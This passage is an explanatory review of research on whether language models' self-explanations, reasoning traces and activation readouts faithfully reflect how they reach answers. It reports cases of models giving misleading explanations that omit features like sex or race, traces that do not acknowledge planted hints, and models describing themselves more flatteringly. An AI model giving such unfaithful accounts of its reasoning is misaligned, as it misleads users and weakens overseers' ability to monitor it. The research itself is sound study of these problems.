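1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The order of the answer and explanation varies at random.
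2. The researchers choose a second record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first question, the answer to it and the second question. It predicts how the first model will answer the second question.
4. The predictor makes another prediction, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The first model answers the second question, and the researchers score both predictions.

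If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, because there were fewer errors to remove. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse.

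The researchers applied the test to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The predictors were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

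Explanations from every model helped on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows half of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
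| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The gain varied widely by topic. It was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions markedly worse (−30%). Explanations also helped more when the model reported high confidence, raising prediction accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 when it reported low confidence. The high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct than the low-confidence ones.

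Some of the gain from explanations may have little to do with the model's actual criteria. When the model's answer stayed the same on the second question, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. Any confident defence of the first answer might do the same by suggesting that the answer is secure. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which made this mistake least, also gained less from the explanations. Their accuracies imply normalised gains of about 24%, against 33% to 36% for the other three predictors. Today's stronger models might gain even less, and results for human readers could differ from those for any of these models.

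### Reasons that mislead every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2. These figures probably overstate the harm, because they include cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation and cases where the model's answer changed by chance.

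In one example, a car would either hit a barrier and kill the four men inside or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, citing its principle of staying on course and arguing that pedestrians deserve protection even if they are crossing illegally. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both reasons still favoured the barrier, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Its first explanation had not mentioned sex, the only thing that had changed.

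On another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the outcomes were equivalent. That could well be true, but this test cannot show whether it is, because the researchers collected only one answer to each question. A model that really picks arbitrarily should give different answers on repeated runs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a misleading explanation when predicting a person's income. It predicted that a white, never-married woman who worked as an executive earned over $50,000, and it called her occupation the dominant factor. When the woman was black and divorced, with everything else the same, it predicted that she earned $50,000 or less. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the example does not show whether race, marital status or both affected the prediction. Across the whole income dataset, misleading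 explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The researchers conclude that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use important features, rather than concealing social bias.

### Why the studies differ on size

Kalyvas and colleagues call model size the strongest determinant of explanation quality, while Mayne and colleagues find no clear trend among commercial models. Much of the disagreement disappears if we compare models of similar size. In the prediction test, the gain for Qwen 3 rose from 11% at 0.6 billion weights to 34% at 14 billion, but only to 36% at 32 billion. For Gemma 3, the gain doubled between 1 and 4 billion weights and then levelled off.

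The flip rates also rose most steeply among small models. When the original answer stayed in the conversation, Llama's flip rate on film reviews was 96.5% with 8 billion weights and 96.0% with 70 billion. But on e-SNLI, Llama kept improving between these sizes. The 12 points per doubling is an average over the whole range, and flip rates can't keep rising that fast once a model flips nearly all its answers. Commercial developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so Mayne and colleagues could only compare product tiers such as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are probably all past the point where size makes much difference.

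The tests also measure different skills. To flip its answer, a model must write well enough to change a text's meaning, though an edit that goes much further than needed still counts as a success. In the prediction test, the model has to name the features that will matter for a similar case, and naming the wrong ones lowers the score, however polished the explanation is. A very small model can also fail to flip its answer because it gives almost every input the same one. Mayne and colleagues found this with Qwen 3 0.6B, and it could partly account for the 4% flip rate of the smallest Llama.

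### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

An explanation could help a predictor merely because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than three years, and Sonnet's on her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the second question, she had been at the company longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they read that model's explanation, and were wrong when they read the other model's.

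On average, the difference was much smaller. A model's own explanations gave gains of 30% to 36%, depending on the family, and outside explanations gave 28% to 33%. The advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5, so outside explanations gave about nine-tenths as much gain. Even GPT-5's advantage amounts to little more than one percentage point of the predictor's accuracy.

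Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the underlying hypothesis as the claim that, with suitable prompting or training, a model can access facts about its own computation that an outsider could not reliably infer from its behaviour. Access to a private reasoning trace could explain part of the advantage, but Gemma 3 models, which produce no such trace, still had a small advantage.

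A simpler possible explanation is that training taught GPT-5.2 that new employees tend to leave. It would then use this belief both to answer questions about employees and to write explanations, so the two would agree without any introspection. Sonnet's explanations would fit GPT-5.2 less well because Sonnet had learned slightly different beliefs. The outside explainers also had only one question and one answer to work from. An outsider that had studied hundreds of GPT-5.2's answers might have explained them as well as GPT-5.2 did.

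Some experiments compare a model's predictions of its own behaviour with an outsider's. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which researchers trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can succeed at this by *self-simulation*, which means working out the answer it would give and then reporting a property of that answer. Self-simulation gives the model an advantage over outsiders, but it doesn't require the model to know how it reached the answer.

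Studies conflict on whether a model can explain its own particular answers better than another model can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained for this task explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They found no such advantage, as each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself.

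Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own unexpected behaviours, mostly drawn from real conversations. These explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because their confident claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong. The causes of such behaviours can be hard to guess. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs when the program's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A model is unlikely to name such a cause when asked for its reasons. In contrast, the medical and income questions that Mayne and colleagues used list a few relevant features, so a model that gives conventional reasons will often name ones that matter.

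Models do poorly at reporting even simple facts about their own workings. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could report their sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software draws tokens. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, models often reported a high temperature when it was actually low.

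Models' statements about their general tendencies are even less reliable than their explanations of single answers. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models how they would behave in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if the user objected. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28). Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. Without the test questions, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

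The small advantage in the prediction test is therefore real, and it is a reason to prefer a model's own explanation to another model's when both are available, but it isn't good evidence that the model has observed its own reasoning.

### Three objections to testing faithfulness

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing tests can establish whether self-explanations are faithful. They mainly criticize tests that alter the input and observe the output. They argue that these tests rest on three assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and that none of the three holds for language models. In a footnote, they set aside simulatability, the idea behind the prediction test.

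A single model can give different answers and explanations on different runs, so one run is weak evidence. This complicates the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The variation can affect the edit test when the model is close to switching answers. In the prediction test, it lowers accuracy both with and without explanations, so it limits the highest possible score but cannot by itself produce a consistent gain over 7,000 pairs. Chance could still explain the result in an individual case, such as the one about the car.

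The tests also assume that a model decides similar inputs in a similar way only if its reasoning is similar. Yet removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so an edit that flips the answer might work because of its phrasing rather than its content. The prediction test largely avoids this problem because it describes every record in a dataset with the same template and changes only the features. Rewording the instructions also made little difference to Qwen3-32B's gain, which was between 26% and 30% with three versions of the prompt. But this shows only that the average was stable, and a user who phrases the second question differently may still get an answer that the explanation did not lead them to expect.

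The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. As with deletion tests of input attributions, a model may answer from stored knowledge instead of the input. The prediction test handles this well because it removes nothing and can change two features together. If the model ignores a feature described as decisive in its explanation, the predictor will tend to be wrong. The test also uses real records, which avoids a problem with the edit test, where a model may respond to peculiarities of text it wrote itself. Stored knowledge can still affect the results in another way, as when Gemini 3 Pro recognised in four explanations that the questions came from a well-known diabetes dataset.

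The first objection therefore applies to the prediction test for single cases but not for averages, the second applies only when the wording changes, and the third does not apply. An explanation can also predict a model's answers without describing its computation. If a model relies on cholesterol, and patients with high cholesterol in the dataset tend to be older, an explanation that cites age may predict the model's answers fairly well.

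### Judging explanations by what people do with them

Given these difficulties, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge explanations by their *actionability*, or how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest that a self-explanation can serve as an argument for a person to examine. A medical model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses, and the doctor would decide. Several models could generate arguments for different sides of a question before a group decides. Explanations could also help developers debug a system or help people contest its decisions.

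The paper is an opinion piece and tests none of these uses. It proposes experiments that would compare people's accuracy, confidence, time and workload with and without explanations. These experiments would measure whether explanations help people. The flip rate and the prediction test do not measure this, since a faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader.

However, Herrewijnen and colleagues also state that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". If that is right, actionability does not avoid the problem of measuring faithfulness, because someone would have to establish that an explanation is faithful before relying on it, using tests that the paper considers unsuitable. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept part of this, and call actionability a complement to faithfulness rather than a substitute.

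Their premise is too strong for some of the uses they recommend. Suppose a model gives a doctor two reasons for a further test, a flat ST segment and chest pain on exertion. The doctor can check both findings in the record and decide whether they justify the test. If they do, the doctor can safely order it, even if the model's answer depended on the patient's age. The danger arises when the reader cannot check the reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

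When an action depends on how the model works, as in debugging or appealing a decision, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it is faithful. A doctor who is told that the model relied on chest pain and the ST segment may trust its answer for a younger patient with the same symptoms, even though the younger age changes that answer. A developer who believes Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation of its income prediction will examine how it treats occupations and overlook race and marital status. Someone contesting an automated decision could waste an appeal on a reason that played no part in it.

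## Does the reasoning text show how the answer was reached?

A reasoning trace can influence the answer because the model writes it first, unlike reasons it gives after answering. If the trace for the heart-disease patient contains "At 58 the balance tips towards disease", the model takes that sentence as input when it computes "yes", so changing the sentence could change the answer.

A trace can therefore be a cause of the answer, but it may not describe the causes completely or accurately. The answer also depends on the prompt, so the model may not use the trace at all. If it does, the trace may still omit something that influenced the answer, such as the patient's age, or the model may use the trace's sentences differently from how a reader would expect. Training does not rule out these problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers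 improve reasoning by rewarding traces that lead to correct answers, and a trace can earn that reward without describing the model's computation.

### What users can read

Most of the best-known chatbots show users a summary of the trace rather than the trace itself. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compared the products of seven companies in March 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users summaries, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed full traces. Developers using a programming interface could get full traces from Anthropic, but only summaries from OpenAI and Google, and nothing from xAI.

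The model does not compute its answer from the summary, so a summary lacks the main advantage that a trace has over an explanation written after the answer. A summary can also omit the sentence that most affected the answer. The experiments described here mostly used full traces from openly available models, so they provide little evidence about the summaries that users of ChatGPT or Claude read.

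### Does the trace mention a planted hint?

In a hidden-hint test, researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as "A professor of cardiology thinks the answer is no". If the answer changes from yes to no, they check whether the reasoning text mentions the professor. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023, when models wrote out their reasoning only if prompted to. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT stands for chain of thought), they used sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, and the feature affected the answers but the reasoning never mentioned it.

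*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer open-weight models, which produce traces without such instructions. The multiple-choice questions came with misleading hints, and in 10,506 cases a model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young searched the trace and the visible answer for words related to the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
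| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About 88% of the traces contained such words, compared with 33% of the answers, so someone who read only the answer would usually miss the hint.

These figures do not show how often models acknowledge relying on a hint, because a trace can contain the word "professor" just from restating the question. *Lie to Me* (2026), which describes a similar test, used two automatic classifiers to decide whether models acknowledged the hint. One combined a keyword search with other models and rated 82.6% of cases as faithful, while the other, a Claude Sonnet model, rated 69.7% as faithful. For hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion, the two differed by 43 percentage points. Young found models most open about these hints, but *Lie to Me* reports that models acknowledged social pressure less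 often than hints that involved breaking rules. The classifiers' ratings differed most on these hints, so the conflict between the studies may have more to do with the scoring than with the models.

Choosing the hinted answer also does not prove that the hint caused the choice. Du and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 moral dilemmas with a hint suggesting an answer. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, but it had given the suggested answer 37% of the time without the hint. If a model would have given the same answer without the hint, there is no influence for its reasoning text to report.

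### Deleting a sentence from the trace

The hint test checks whether a trace leaves something out. Researchers can also test whether the sentences in a trace had the effect they appear to have, for example by deleting one, having the model continue from the shortened trace and seeing what changes.

One experiment used this method to test whether people can tell which sentences depend on which. The researchers collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school-level arithmetic problems. They deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model regenerate a later "target" sentence. Another language model rated the similarity of the two versions from 1 to 10. Each of the 50 resulting questions offered four earlier sentences as options, only one of which substantially changed the target sentence when deleted. Participants had to pick that sentence. As a clue, they saw how the target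 sentence would begin without it.

The 80 participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Participants who had a scientific or technical background, used AI more often, or took longer over a question did no better than others. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance and suggests that something in Qwen's traces drew readers to the wrong sentences.

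Pooling the answers helped only a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same option. The researchers report the accuracy of these majority choices as 42% in one place and 40% in another. Only 40% can be right, because 10 correct answers out of 25 make 40% and 11 make 44%.

One question concerned a man who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. Qwen's trace equates a 100% increase with doubling and a 150% increase with 2.5 times the original value, then goes back and forth over whether this is right. The target sentence is "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." Most participants picked the earlier sentence about doubling, which makes the same point. But when the researchers deleted it, the target sentence stayed much the same. The target did change when they deleted an early sentence that restated the 150% figure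 from the problem. The model then began, "Wait, 150% of the original value".

### Is a changed sentence a fair measure?

The house example also casts doubt on the measure. The deleted sentence only restated the 150% figure, which was still in the problem and which the trace repeated several sentences later. It is therefore hard to attribute the change in what the model wrote next to a missing premise. The sentence about doubling may have seemed unimportant only because the model could easily produce the same idea again. Leave-one-out scoring of prompts has the same weakness when two sentences state the same fact.

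The model can also replace the target sentence with a different one that leads to the same result. In a problem about dance classes, the target sentence was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." Without the crucial sentence, the model began to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead. The test counts this as a substantial change, although both calculations give 4.

The researchers made the models always choose the most probable token, so that random sampling could not affect the comparison. But if two continuations are almost equally probable, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change which one the model chooses, and the test records only that change. Repeated runs with random sampling would show how far the probabilities had moved.

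The experiment therefore shows that people are poor at predicting how a trace's wording will change when a sentence is missing, but not that they are equally poor at finding the steps that determined the final answer. The problems were also so easy that the models could probably have solved them in many ways.

### Measuring a step by its effect on the answer

Du and colleagues measure importance without deleting anything. They stop the trace just before a step and have the model complete it 50 times. They then add the step and have the model complete the trace another 50 times. If V(s) is the share of completions from the shorter text s that reach the model's original answer, and Q(s, a) is the share after adding step a, then the step's *advantage* is

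A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A reasoning trace for a competition geometry problem contained two steps that look like routine checks, one for a possible error in the problem setup and a later one for a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The first had no effect on the probability of the original answer, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

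Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In ordinary step-by-step answers to mathematics problems by Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and the share was even lower in the long traces it wrote with its reasoning mode on. Hard competition problems nearly always produced at least one consequential step, but easier problems, including the school problems in GSM8K, the collection used in the deletion experiment, did so less often.

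A step with no advantage may still be necessary. Suppose a model always evaluates a logical expression correctly by working through its parts. Writing down the value of one part does not make the right answer more likely, because the model was going to write it anyway. But if it had written the wrong value, the answer might have been wrong too. The same caution applies to a result for Qwen3-1.7B. With its reasoning mode on, the model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, up from 24% with the mode off. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before the response began. However, the completions they counted still included the rest of the reasoning. The figures therefore show that the model would reliably reach the right answer, but not whether it could have done so without the remaining steps.

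The researchers then asked other language models to judge from the text which steps were consequential. The best untrained judge performed far below the limit set by noise in the measurements. Training helped mainly with wrong answers. When trained judges picked the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% of their picks were consequential in responses with wrong answers, close to the noise limit of about 61%. In responses with right answers, only 8% to 16% were, although the limit was 72%. Many consequential steps in wrong answers were the final statement of the answer, which is easy to spot.

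This supports the main conclusion of the deletion experiment with a different method, using readers trained on about 1,200 traces. A sentence's wording is weak evidence of how much it mattered. People also agree little about which steps mattered most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 participants which step in short pieces of reasoning by GPT-5 led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across six formats, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

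### How readable are traces?

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text on questions about which events overlapped in time:

- full traces from DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o mini
- explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote afterwards from the question, trace and answer
- short, verified traces that an algorithm built from the relevant facts

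Four groups of 25 people each saw one kind of text, with five questions and answers. They rated the text from 1 to 5 and reported how demanding the task was. The table gives some of the scores.

| | Full trace | Summary | Later explanation | Verified trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the model's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Found every step easy to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
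| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Full traces did worst on every measure of interpretability, and people found them the most demanding and frustrating. Participants found verified traces the least mentally demanding and summaries the least frustrating, and said later explanations took the least effort. Yet when smaller models were trained on each of the four kinds of text, full traces produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four.

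These ratings measure only perceived understanding. Participants gave the highest scores to text that did not come from a language model, so it could not have shown them how one had reasoned. The survey's "faithfulness" questions asked whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it fitted the facts in the passage, but did not test whether it was faithful to the model's computation.

### Making long traces easier to inspect

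In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) present a tool that organises the full reasoning trace of DeepSeek-R1. The tool, ReTrace, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide the trace into phases such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. Users see a short summary of each phase, either in blocks that fill the screen or along a timeline, and can click through to the original sentences.

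Eighteen people used both displays and the plain text, with a different problem for each format. With either display, they summarised the model's strategy better, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2 compared with 1 for plain text. They also estimated far more accurately how much of the trace was checking, as expected, since the displays showed the proportion. The block display significantly reduced reported workload. Neither display made people significantly faster or better at judging whether the answer was correct. They were right in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline, so the problems left almost no room for improvement in accuracy.

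The tool did show how repetitive traces can be. In one problem, the model had to work out how many clips Natalia sold if 48 friends bought one in April and half as many did in May. About 65% of the steps in the trace went into refining and checking the answer. One participant noticed that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag to help people find errors in reasoning traces. They first surveyed nine experienced users, who complained that traces were long and repetitive and had trouble connecting conclusions to premises when the model corrected itself. ReasonDiag splits the trace into sentences and uses a language model to link each conclusion to its premises. It then searches the web to check facts and checks the logic with a program that tests whether statements are consistent. It draws red lines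 to show how an error may have spread.

On 13 traces that people had annotated sentence by sentence, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. The researchers preferred to catch more errors even if that meant more false alarms, since users can check the flagged sentences themselves. Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. There was no comparison group, so these ratings do not show how much the tool improves on plain text.

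In a trace about baseball statistics, one user noticed that the model first gave a figure with the words "but I'm not sure", then repeated it later as fact without having checked it. Finding such mistakes can help someone decide whether to accept the argument. But a language model infers ReasonDiag's links from the text. The links show which premises a conclusion appears to need, and the deletion and resampling experiments give reason to doubt that the model that wrote the trace used those premises in the same way. In presenting ReTrace, Felder and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how accurately a trace reflects the model's underlying processes.

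Extra structure can also mislead readers. Lim and colleagues planted errors in some GPT-5 reasoning and compared plain step-by-step text with more structured formats. Participants' favourite format sets out a plan before carrying it out (26% of votes, against 22% for plain text), but they located only 57.1% of the planted errors in it, compared with 95.5% in plain text. They also saw errors in 19.2% of correct planned texts, compared with 7.7% of correct plain ones. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so the difference in false alarms comes from a handful of responses. The reasoning was also only about four steps long, which makes plain text easier to check than a trace with hundreds of steps.

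The best format for a model's reasons may depend on the task. *Graphionale* (2026) reports that showing reasons as a graph instead of text helped people judge answers to hard verbal problems but hindered them on visual puzzles.

### Can an incomplete trace still explain?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that traces are neither sufficient nor necessary for trustworthy interpretability. A trace can read well and still misrepresent what led to the answer, and researchers can study a model by other means, such as changing its input or examining its activations. In a version from November 2026, they ask researchers to test whether a trace is faithful enough for the decision at hand before treating it as an explanation, and to report the results alongside any claim about interpretability. They still support using traces for communication and for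 monitoring models.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to using hint tests as evidence of unfaithfulness. A trace must leave things out because it compresses a vast number of parallel calculations into a line of text, so in their view a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the models were allowed to generate more text, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings.

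They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the trace even when the trace does not mention it. In the heart-disease case, a professor's opinion that the patient is healthy might lead the model to write more about his normal cholesterol and less about his chest pain. The answer "no" would then follow from what the model wrote. One can detect this by placing the trace written with the hint after a prompt without the hint. If the answer is still "no", the trace carried the hint's influence.

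This is a good reason not to treat every omission as proof that the trace had no role. But an incomplete trace can mislead readers as much as a false one when they try to predict how the answer would change. A doctor who sees only the remarks about cholesterol will not know that the professor's opinion prompted them, and will wrongly expect the same answer without that opinion.

A different reply comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggests thinking of the trace more as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan than as a story about its reasoning. A model sends each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can complete before it has to write something down. It may need to write out intermediate results and read them back to multiply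 two long numbers, but it needs no notes to copy an answer from a hint. Hint tests therefore tend to examine traces on tasks that the model can do without them.

Du and colleagues' results on the 100 moral dilemmas fit this account. Without a cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. With a cue, only 15% did, and in the rest even the steps that mentioned the cue made no measurable difference. This does not contradict Zaman and Srivastava, because if the cue makes a model certain to write a particular argument, that argument will have no advantage even if the answer depends on it.

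Du and colleagues also note earlier findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model cannot perform well without them. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a plan for a complicated action will be hard to hide if the model has to write it out. But a model can depend on a text without using it as a person would. Bhambri and colleagues point to experiments in which models did better after training on traces whose content was wrong, as long as the final answers were right.

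The heart-disease question lists a few features and asks for a yes or no, so a model can probably answer it without a scratchpad. If the trace leaves out the patient's age, the doctor should not conclude that age played no part. Changing the age and asking again would be a better test.

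## Can a model's internal activations be put into words?

If the heart-disease patient's age affected the model's answer, it did so through the activations, the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer. A reasoning trace can omit the age, so researchers look in the activations for influences that the model hasn't written down. Activations are hard to interpret, even in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards. It represents each token at each layer with 768 numbers, and no label shows which of them relate to age.

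### Labels for neurons and features

To label a neuron, a single unit of the network, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most and asks a language model what they have in common. If the passages all concern blocked arteries, the label might be "reduced blood flow to the heart". But some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition program responded to pictures of both cats and cars.

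Many researchers therefore label *features* instead. They train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few features, which are directions from a large dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that sparse autoencoders are mostly unnecessary because researchers can now understand most neurons directly.

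Researchers usually test a label by checking whether it predicts when the neuron or feature will be active on new text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats a warning from the OpenAI researchers who automated neuron labelling in 2023 that this test can't distinguish what a component does from something that merely accompanies it. Suppose all the test passages about blocked arteries come from cardiology reports. A feature that responds to the style of those reports would then pass the test with a label about blood flow, but the label would wrongly predict that the feature is active on a patient's own account of his chest pain. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write labels from a feature's direction, without example passages, but it scores them by their agreement with existing labels, which may themselves be wrong.

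An accurate label for a feature doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on incomplete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna", the name that appears only once. Some features responded strongly to one name. Removing them weakened the model's preference for that name, but after Munigety removed fifteen at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts. The features that responded most selectively to one name tended to affect the answer least.

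### Asking a model about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built oracles for four models, including Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will interpret.

The oracle's prompt gives a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software adds one activation from the model under study. If h is the oracle's own activation at that point and v is the activation to interpret, the result is

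h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow in space. The added part has the direction of v and the length of h, so activations from different layers and sources all arrive at a comparable strength.

Training requires questions with known answers, and the researchers used about a million examples. Some were questions about a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, to be answered using only activations from the conversation that followed. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. For the rest, the answer was up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the stretch of text that produced the activations.

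A good oracle should be able to report information that is not in the text. The main tests used models with hidden information. In one, researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activations. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best existing method on three of four such tasks.

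Another test checked whether an oracle only recovers the input text and reasons from that, which researchers call *text inversion*. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them a prompt that contained only a person's name. When asked for details such as that person's favourite food or country, oracles for the openly available models were right about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Untrained copies of the open models were right about 5% of the time. The trained oracles were therefore recovering some information that wasn't in the prompt, although most of their answers were wrong.

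An oracle also gives no warning when it is unsure, because it isn't trained to express doubt. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction. If a doctor asks an oracle whether age influenced the diagnosis, a "yes" may reflect only how plausible that sounds.

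### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, published a method in May 2026 that needs no questions. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, consists of two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training works as follows:

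1. The original model processes a passage, and the software copies its activation h at one position and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. It rescales h to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which stops at the layer that h came from, reads z and produces its own activation, AR(z).
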